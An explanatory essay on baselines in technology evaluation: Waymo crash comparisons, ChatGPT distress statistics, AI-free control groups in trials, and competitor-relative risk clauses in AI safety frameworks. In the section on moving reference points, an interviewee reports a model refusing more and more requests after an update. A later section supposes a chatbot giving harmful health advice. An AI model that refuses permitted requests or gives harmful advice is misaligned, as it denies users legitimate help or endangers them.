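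The result depends on that judgement. Counting every driverless Waymo crash in the final sample gives about 7.4 crashes per million miles, about 80% more than human drivers, while counting only the clear cases gives 88% fewer. The published figure of 68% fewer also includes the "maybes", so it is more cautious than the 88% figure.

Location matters too, because robotaxis spend more of their time on busy streets. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of a little over a square kilometre and weighted the human crash rate by where Waymo drives:

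human rate = Σ (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

This is the same kind of weighted average as the one for Town A and Town B. The correction raised the police-reported human crash rate by 38% in San Francisco, 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. But it lowered the human rate for Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which were mostly in the quiet Sunset district.

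Waymo's robotaxis also drive more at night, with 40.5% of their San Francisco miles falling between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Matching Waymo's hours alone raised the human rate there by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, later matched place and time together over 127 million Waymo miles, which made the human rate 1.41 to 1.71 times as high. Compared with that baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (77% to 88%), 86% fewer with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

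Nearly all these corrections raise the human rate, and Waymo's employees devised several of them. That is a reason to see what happens without them. Starting from the published 82% for injury crashes, the effect of each choice is roughly as follows:

| Change to the method | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Match the time of day as well | 83% |
| Ignore where in each city Waymo drives | 75% to 79% |
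| Don't correct for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Make neither correction | 64% to 69% |
| Count human crashes, not vehicles in crashes | 68% |

The last row is a mistake rather than a choice. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The two rates differ because a typical crash involves two vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

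### San Francisco

The choice of geographic boundary can matter more than any of these corrections. An IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco but 76% lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog (2026), a news site critical of car traffic, suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the difference. The human benchmark probably explains more of it, because it covered the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

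| Human baseline for police-reported crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's 1.56 is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urban area (IIHS) | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco County | 5.86 | 73% |
| The county, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 81% |

The table mixes two studies with different years and rules, so it is only a rough guide. The human mileage is also uncertain, since Teoh and colleagues noticed that the official figure for San Francisco jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error. Still, someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in central San Francisco should care about crashes there, so the county is the better baseline.

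IIHS and Waymo agree on much of the method, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Researchers from Waymo, IIHS, the rival robotaxi company Cruise and several universities wrote *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how to do such studies. Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirming its own results.

Other objections concern whether the results apply to other driving conditions and vehicles. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). A result from Phoenix in dry weather is weak evidence about Minneapolis in January, and neither the human nor the Waymo data includes much snow. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the vehicles they studied, not to other companies' cars.

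Waymo's cars also often travel empty. Nearly half of those in the IIHS sample's 64 crashes had nobody inside. If crashes of empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 40% more injury crashes. Fewer injuries because cars are empty is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

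### Average drivers, careful drivers and the law

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes essay by a supporter of driverless cars, argues that the industry, its critics and its regulators talk past each other because they use different standards. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point. A car that beats the average drives better than people currently do, but it may still drive worse than they could, and the comparison doesn't prove that the car is "safe".

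Waymo defends average human driving as a baseline because it measures the effect on the status quo. That baseline is the right one for judging whether roads have become safer if robotaxis replace average driving, but they may not. A passenger might otherwise have ridden with a professional driver or driven home drunk. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxis across a wide range of outcomes.

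A stricter baseline would change the numbers only modestly. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, only two points smaller than against the average, even though the newer cars had about 14% and 20% fewer claims. Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. But if drunk drivers covered 1% of miles and accounted for 30% of injury crashes, a share that is surely too high, the sober rate would be 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or 71% of the average, and Waymo's 82% reduction would become 75%.

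Waymo's own stricter standard, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), is a computer model of a driver who is never drunk, always watches the danger, and has a human reaction time. In 2022 Waymo simulated this driver and its own system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, each in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. A simulation can put both drivers in exactly the same situation, which crash records never do, but the set of crashes was small and Waymo built both the model driver and the system it was compared with.

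Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since many crashes happen when somebody isn't careful. It is also hard to test with crash records, because no police database identifies careful drivers. The second aim involves a counterfactual comparison with roads without automated vehicles.

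Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took the counterfactual approach in 2017. It held that licensing is justifiable only if automated driving can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. If so, some unavoidable risk need not prevent approval. A car that had half as many crashes as the average driver but sometimes drove into parked fire engines in broad daylight could pass this test and fail Britain's first test. It would reduce harm overall but make mistakes no careful driver would make.

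Total harm also depends on how much extra driving the robotaxis cause. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so total injury crashes fall if more than 18% of its miles replace ordinary human driving. Waymo argues that it would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but this is wrong, because even a small number of miles would add crashes if every trip replaced a walk.

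### Too few deaths to count

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough. The standard calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND. If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, that chance has to be 5% or less:

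e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 2.996 ÷ r, or roughly 3 ÷ r

The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the year Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by the US rate) without a death. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has driven nearly 275 million miles, but its record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the crash still counts in the comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were hit while stopped. Each death raises the number of miles needed to show that Waymo's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

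The figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles also uses the wrong unit, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, so about half the distance could be enough to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers.

| Fatal crashes or deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
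|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

Human crash rates also vary by place. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found 7.5 times as many fatal-crash involvements per mile in Memphis as in Boston (*High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*). A fleet in Boston would therefore have to drive 7.5 times as far as one in Memphis to show that its fatal-crash rate matches that of local human drivers.

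IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only 1.1. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Serious injuries are more common, so researchers can compare their rates after fewer miles, but a system could in principle prevent most injuries and still cause a few unusual, deadly crashes.

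### The cost of waiting

Holding driverless cars back until there is enough evidence that they are safe could lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves, in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared a policy of releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran a model of US road deaths under many combinations of assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how human driving changes. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term cases and all the long-term ones, sometimes more than half a million over several decades.

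The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the cars are safer than the drivers they replace from the first day, and early release speeds up their improvement or at least doesn't slow it, waiting can only lose lives. The model is most useful for estimating how many. It also depends on someone being able to tell when a car is 10% safer, which would take billions of miles if safety is measured by deaths, as calculated above.

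A public backlash could also reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues describe how single crashes helped end two driverless-car programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Suppose driverless cars cover a fifth of the miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 800 lives a year, and if they are 90% safer, they save 7,200. Releasing the 10% safer cars ten years early saves 8,000 lives, but a scandal that delayed the 90% safer cars by more than about 13 months would cancel that gain.

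Waymo cites RAND's model as a reason not to wait for self-driving cars to be perfect before deploying them. If Waymo's own figures are right, its cars are already in the range RAND classed as nearly perfect, at least for injuries on the streets where they drive. The choice between deploying now and waiting is harder for newer companies, whose cars may be only slightly better than human drivers.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

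In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the figures a lot.

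The numbers are useful for deciding how many crisis specialists to consult or how carefully ChatGPT must respond, but they don't show whether ChatGPT makes people better or worse. OpenAI would report 0.15% if all 1.2 million people had been planning suicide before they opened the app and the conversation led 100,000 of them to seek help. It would report the same figure if 100,000 of them would never have considered suicide without the chatbot.

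Comparing the figure with the general population doesn't solve this. In the US government's 2023 drug-use and health survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was planning in only one week of the year, the weekly rate would be 0.027%, and ChatGPT's figure would be more than five times as high. If each was planning in ten weeks, the weekly rate would be 0.27%, and ChatGPT's figure would be a little over half of that. The survey also asks people directly, whereas OpenAI infers intent from what users type, and many users who are planning suicide presumably never mention it to a chatbot. In addition, the survey covers only the US, while ChatGPT has users in many countries.

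Detection errors could account for much of the count. Suppose 0.05% of users were planning suicide and the software flagged all of them. Mistakenly flagging just one in a thousand of the other users would bring the total to 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. A better chatbot might also raise the count, because people confide more in something that responds well.

Even with perfect measurement, comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could be misleading because people choose whether to use it. Someone who can't sleep and has nobody to call may be more likely to open a chatbot, while severe depression can stop people from doing much at all. Nobody knows what these users would have done without ChatGPT. Some might have called a crisis line, while others might have searched for suicide methods or told no one.

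In the same report, OpenAI said clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is evidence that the answers improved, but not that fewer people came to harm. Because the baseline is an earlier AI, the comparison also doesn't show whether either model does better than a friend or a crisis line.

To estimate a chatbot's effect on people, researchers would need to measure distress the same way in users and non-users, both before the users started and afterwards. Staggered launches and long outages could help, because they change who has access for reasons unrelated to anyone's mental health. If emergency visits for self-harm rose or fell in places that lost access relative to places that kept it, the chatbot would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also ask people who had been in crisis what they would have turned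 to instead, though they may not remember accurately.

OpenAI could also run a trial that introduces a new safeguard to a random half of users first and, with their consent, links the results to health records. This would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than of ChatGPT as a whole. The trial would have to be very large, as would one measuring road deaths. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and reliably detecting a 20% reduction within a year (80% power at the two-sided 5% level) would take roughly 2.5 million people in each group. Few organisations other than the big AI companies could recruit that many. A trial that counted emergency visits could be smaller, because they are far more common than deaths.

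## What people would otherwise do, and the loss of AI-free control groups

A counterfactual baseline requires knowing what share of people would have used each alternative to AI. For everyday questions, researchers have gathered some evidence by asking users what they would have done instead, tracking their browsing and paying them to give up AI for a while, but nobody knows where people in distress would have turned without ChatGPT.

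### Asking users and watching them

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the research company Dscout asked 2,000 people, as they arrived at ChatGPT or Gemini, how they would have done the same task without AI. The most common answer was a search engine (Brown, 2026, *5 Things We Learned Observing 2,000 Verified AI Users*). For learning, shopping and major decisions, more than 70% said they would have searched.

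Asking people on the spot avoids faulty memory, but the question assumes that they would have done the task at all. Chatbots make asking so easy that people probably ask many things they would never have bothered to look up. Brown also found that most people seeking personal advice or help with a major decision already knew what they needed to do and wanted a second opinion. Without AI, some of them would presumably have gone ahead with no second opinion. People who let a company watch them may also be less likely to be asking about something embarrassing.

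Researchers at Bocconi University used browsing logs, which don't rely on self-reports, to follow American households that gained access to ChatGPT's search feature. According to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*, these households made 3.14 fewer ordinary searches a week than similar households that didn't use chatbots, a drop of 9.4%, and the gap grew to 17% after 20 weeks. When the researchers compared ChatGPT users who got the feature in December 2024 with users who got it two months later, the drop was only 4.9%. The smaller figure is more believable because two groups of ChatGPT users are more alike than users and non-users.

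Substitution appears lower in the logs than in the Dscout answers. Suppose a household asks ChatGPT ten questions a week, and each question that replaces a search replaces only one. Then 3.14 fewer searches means that about 31% of the questions replaced a search, less than half the share that Dscout's users reported for some tasks. Without ChatGPT, people might have asked a friend the other questions, or not asked them at all. But people also search to check what a chatbot told them, which adds searches and hides some of the substitution. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who took up a chatbot in 2023 or early 2024 then visited more websites each week.

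Tappin points out that logs also don't record anything people do offline. This matters most for health and emotional support, where people might otherwise turn to a doctor or a relative. The Oxford trial's control group mostly relied on web searches and trusted medical sites, but its members were reading about imaginary patients, so they could not see a doctor.

### Clicks lost to AI summaries

People don't choose to use Google's AI Overviews, so it makes little sense to ask what they would have done otherwise, and researchers look at clicks instead. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from 900 American adults. On pages with an Overview, they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in only 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. The data can't show that the Overviews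 caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that take fewer clicks anyway.

An experiment avoids this problem. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 American Chrome users install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed the Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who couldn't. (A later summary by Agarwal (2026) gives 39.8%.) The number of searches stayed the same.

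Even with the Overviews hidden, people made only 61 clicks per 100 searches. So for many searches, the alternative to reading an Overview is reading only the short extracts on the results page. A fair search baseline for the Overviews' accuracy would have to include those extracts as well as the full web pages, but nobody seems to have graded the extracts.

The share of searches that end without a click is a poor measure of what AI has replaced. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* puts it at up to 68% in the US in early 2026, but that includes searches for things like the weather or a football score, which Google showed on its own page long before it had AI Overviews.

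Clicks also don't show whether people learned anything true. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment found it just as easy to get information without the Overviews, but someone who reads a wrong answer stated confidently may also think the information was easy to get.

### Paying people to stop

The most direct way to find out what AI replaces is to take it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who stopped for 14 days became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others (p = 0.03) and met more people in person. They didn't spend significantly more or less time working.

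This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness, because those compared a chat with YouTube or sitting alone. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some replaced it with other people, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described turning to people for something they would have asked AI. Another 42.3% reported little or no change.

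The study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who depended on it heavily. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use AI for emotional support. In the one-day group, 26% of participants missed the final survey, compared with 14% in the 14-day group, but adjusting for this difference gave similar results.

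The ban was also incomplete. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from any device, but they relied on participants to report using other chatbots on their phones. The main text does not mention Google's AI Overviews, which participants who went back to searching would presumably have seen.

Banning a control group from using AI would not recreate life before chatbots, even if everyone in it complied. Participants may have lost the habit of doing a task themselves, and everyone around them still has AI. Tappin suggests that a friend they would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot.

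Diaries can record the questions that go unanswered, which most of this research misses. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten office workers went without language models for four days. Each time they wanted one, they wrote down the prompt they would have typed and how they solved the problem instead. Every day they also noted any tasks they couldn't finish. Ten people are far too few to estimate how common each alternative is, but a larger diary study of health questions would supply the shares needed for a weighted baseline.

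### AI in the control group

An internet-only control group used to be free of AI by default, but now its participants may see Google's AI Overviews, depending on what they search for. Overviews appeared for 18% of searches in the study of 900 adults, which used data from early 2025, and for 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment in January and February 2026. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Google showed one for 97% of English queries. These figures come from different mixes of searches, so they aren't a trend. Participants in a trial would probably see Overviews often, because they spend their time asking questions rather than looking for a shop's website.

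If researchers leave AI Overviews on in the control group's search engine, they compare one AI with another. In an invented example, 30% of people get a task right with the search engines of 2023, 40% with search that includes AI answers, and 45% with a chatbot. The chatbot's effect is 15 percentage points compared with the 2023 search engines and 5 compared with search that includes AI answers. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees the control group labelled "internet-only" may think the 5-point effect is relative to search without AI.

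Researchers can remove the AI answers, as Active Site did by blocking them on its laboratory's network, but the removal can fail partway through a study. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues with 1,100 Chrome users, some of whom had an extension that hid Google's AI Overviews. Google changed its page during the study, and the extension then missed about half of the Overviews.

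People in the control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where someone in the control group usually can't get the drug. Bonuses for good results get participants to try as hard as they would in real life, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat.

If AI helps everybody equally, cheating shrinks the measured effect in a simple way:

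measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose AI raises success by 20 percentage points, and 90% of the AI group use it, but so do 30% of the control group, secretly. The trial will show an effect of only 20 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 12 points. Researchers who know the real rates of use can divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the 20-point effect, but those rates are hard to learn because control participants who used AI have reason to hide it. Without the correction, a medical trial would understate how useful AI is, and a biosecurity trial would understate how dangerous it is.

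### METR's developer trials

Refusal to work without AI is harder to correct for than cheating, because people who refuse leave no data. METR had this problem when it repeated a trial of AI coding tools.

In the original trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

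| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI now likely speeds developers up, but it considers its own figures, which seem to show a shift from a slowdown to a slight speed-up, a bad guide to the size of the effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because being assigned to do it without AI would be too painful.

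Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer submits all of the first kind but only half of the second, the trial sees 60 tasks with a 5% saving and 20 with a 50% saving, and the average falls to about 16%. If the developer holds back all 40, it falls to 5%. In general,

measured saving = true average saving + Cov(s, g) ÷ E[s]

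where g is the saving on a task, s is the chance that the developer submits it, and the covariance, Cov, is negative when developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Randomisation does nothing about this. It makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but they are the wrong tasks. The confidence interval gives no warning either.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This damages the randomisation. If people give up on the slowest tasks only when they have no AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

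Holding tasks back biases the result only to the extent that developers can tell where AI helps, and METR found in its first trial that developers' estimates could be quite unreliable. If developers guessed at random, the missing tasks would be average ones and there would be no bias. But the difference between two hours and 20 is hard to misjudge, so METR is probably right to treat its estimate as a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, reached a 20% speed-up by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour AI, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. The difference gives an idea of how much the missing tasks and people could matter, but 20% is not presented as a best guess.

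METR (2026) tried in July to estimate productivity without a control group. It used an economic model to infer the overall productivity of Anthropic's contributors from an eightfold increase in their code output. Researchers write more code when code takes less effort to produce, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but its counterfactual comes from the model's assumptions instead of from people working without AI.

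### A moving reference point

The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 were already struggling to say what a control group should have access to. Some allowed only basic web search, while others provided human experts or other software. A new drug often replaces an older one, but a language model is added to tools that people go on using, so it isn't obvious what to withhold from the control group.

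The AI under test can also change. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more and more requests after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at once, the trial still measures the effect of having a changing product for three months. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same group are no longer getting the same treatment.

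Users also get better with practice. One interviewee noted that a trial measures how well people use a model now, but a safety decision often depends on how well they will use it in a few years.

Another interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts so gradually that nobody notices how far capability has risen. Suppose 10% of people can do a dangerous task with 2023 search tools. Each year a new AI raises that share by 4 percentage points, and a year later it is part of ordinary search. A trial whose control group uses current search tools would find a 4-point uplift every year, while the share of people who can do the task rises from 10% to 30% in five years.

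Researchers could detect a rising baseline from the control group's success rate, provided they publish it and keep the task the same. This makes old results, such as those of Active Site's control group, more valuable. A new AI-free group would be harder to recruit, and its members might have spent years learning biology from chatbots.

### Remedies and their costs

Most of the remedies in the table come from Paskov and colleagues' interviews. The last two are METR's ideas for its own trials.

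| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the baseline, and agree on standard ones | Trials that can't be compared | Stating it is almost free, but a standard needs agreement and goes out of date |
| Blocked networks or restricted laptops | Cheating | Equipment, supervision and a less realistic setting |
| Fixed model versions | Changes during the trial | Needs the developer's help, and the result describes an ageing model |
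| Staggered roll-outs | Recruiting people and making them give up AI | Needs the company's help, and the comparison ends once everyone has access |
| Shorter trials with higher pay | Refusal | Money, and slow effects go unseen |
| Tasks chosen by the researchers | Held-back tasks | The work is less like what people really do |

METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

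Staggered roll-outs look like the best trade-off. One interviewee pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway, so the experiment takes little extra effort. The Bocconi researchers used the staged release of ChatGPT's search feature this way. But people still waiting for a product can use a rival's AI, so a roll-out measures what one more product adds to the AI they already have and can't recreate a pre-AI baseline.

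*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers many of the same topics and also recommends fixed model versions and a named counterfactual. Some interviewees suggested removing participants who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the trial so that cheats confess and researchers can exclude their data. The guidelines instead recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main result, and correcting for actual AI use only as a check. The guidelines' approach is better because people who cheat may be the ones who were stuck, and removing them would leave a control group that looks more capable than it was.

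The guidelines also recommend giving the control group the same interface as the AI group, with the AI features switched off. This isolates what the AI contributes, but it conflicts with the counterfactual baseline because nobody at home would use a chatbot interface without the chatbot. A trial of whether people are better off with the product should give the control group their usual tools, even if those look completely different.

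The guidelines also set a threshold of p below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, so that false alarms don't mislead a young field. At 80% power, that takes about 70% more participants. In a biosecurity trial, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the stricter threshold seems a mistake unless the trial is enlarged to match. The extra participants will be hard to find because so many people don't want to work without AI, and adding them would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. If METR recruited another 40 developers, for example, it would still have no data on those who refuse.

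## Baselines in company safety policies and in law

AI companies also choose a baseline when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Most large developers have published a safety framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks typically cover a few severe, irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause until it has enough safeguards. Several companies compare a new model's risk with that of their rivals' models, which can give them a reason to use weaker safeguards when a rival is careless.

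### The 2024 framework for open models

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI policy during an argument about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, and usually can't see what they do with it. Critics feared that open models would help with scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk these models add to what older technology and closed models already pose. They proposed six steps for answering this, and one of their examples was fake sexual images of real people:

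| Step | What it covers | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk | Harm that happens without open models | People already used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media platforms can remove the images |
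| Marginal risk | What open models add | Non-experts can use models tuned to depict a specific person |
| New defences | How society could respond | Many models run on a laptop, so recalling them is hopeless, but crackdowns on the tuned versions are possible |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Smaller or encrypted platforms may remove nothing |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They judged the added risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

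Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six couldn't show an increase in risk on their own, but did not say the studies were wrong. For example, showing that an open model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens doesn't establish that it increases risk if the same facts are on the web.

The February 2024 verdict on software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, so it doesn't refute the verdict, but a company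 relying on that verdict today would need to redo the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also didn't specify the baseline, which could be the world before open models, a closed release of the same model, or something hypothetical. Companies that adopted the idea could therefore choose their own.

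### Competitors' models as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. These were the six companies' policies at that time:

| Company and date of policy | Operative words | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacks equivalent ones | A rival's model, finished or imminent |
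| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" | A rival's model with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security for a model not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Everything else available, apparently including rivals' models |
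| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers uplift "over and above currently available tools and information" | Existing tools, including open models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Public research and tools, perhaps including AI |

Amazon's wording is the closest to an internet-only control, which Gupta and colleagues also used when they tested an Amazon model. Meta's wording is the most permissive if read literally. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attack could still happen using the other. This is the pre-emption problem again. Williams and colleagues say, however, that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

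Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause is narrower. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, judge that its own change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

That last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it sets a low minimum. If one developer's safeguards stop 20% of attempted misuse and everyone else's stop 95%, the others could all drop to 21% and still satisfy it. Only the condition about overall risk could stop them, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

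OpenAI gave marginal risk its own section in its April 2025 framework. In May 2026, it still called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra as its first critical model. A rival with a similar marginal risk clause could cite Astra's release if it considered OpenAI's safeguards too weak.

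### The companies' reasons and GovAI's replies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a similar reason for their clauses. If a dangerous model is already available without good safeguards, strict safeguards on another model may barely reduce the total risk. The frameworks don't mention competition, but safeguards take time and money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot of extra computing for protection that an attacker can avoid by switching to another company's model.

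Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know this, because it would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would make little difference. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret. If a company is 80% likely to be right about each of the three points, and its errors are independent, it is right about all three only 51% of the time. It probably also errs more often towards the answer that saves it money.

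Attackers may also fail to switch to the model with the weakest safeguards, because they may not know which one it is or may find it hard to run. Other attackers would gain from using two companies' models together, because the models have different strengths.

For accidents, the companies' argument mostly fails, because ordinary users don't seek out the least safe model. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users might give seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each week with its safeguards, and to five in a million without them. A rival with 10 million users and no safeguards would do so at the higher rate. Together they would give such advice to 150 people a week, 50 of them the rival's users. If the larger company dropped its safeguards too, the total would rise to 550.

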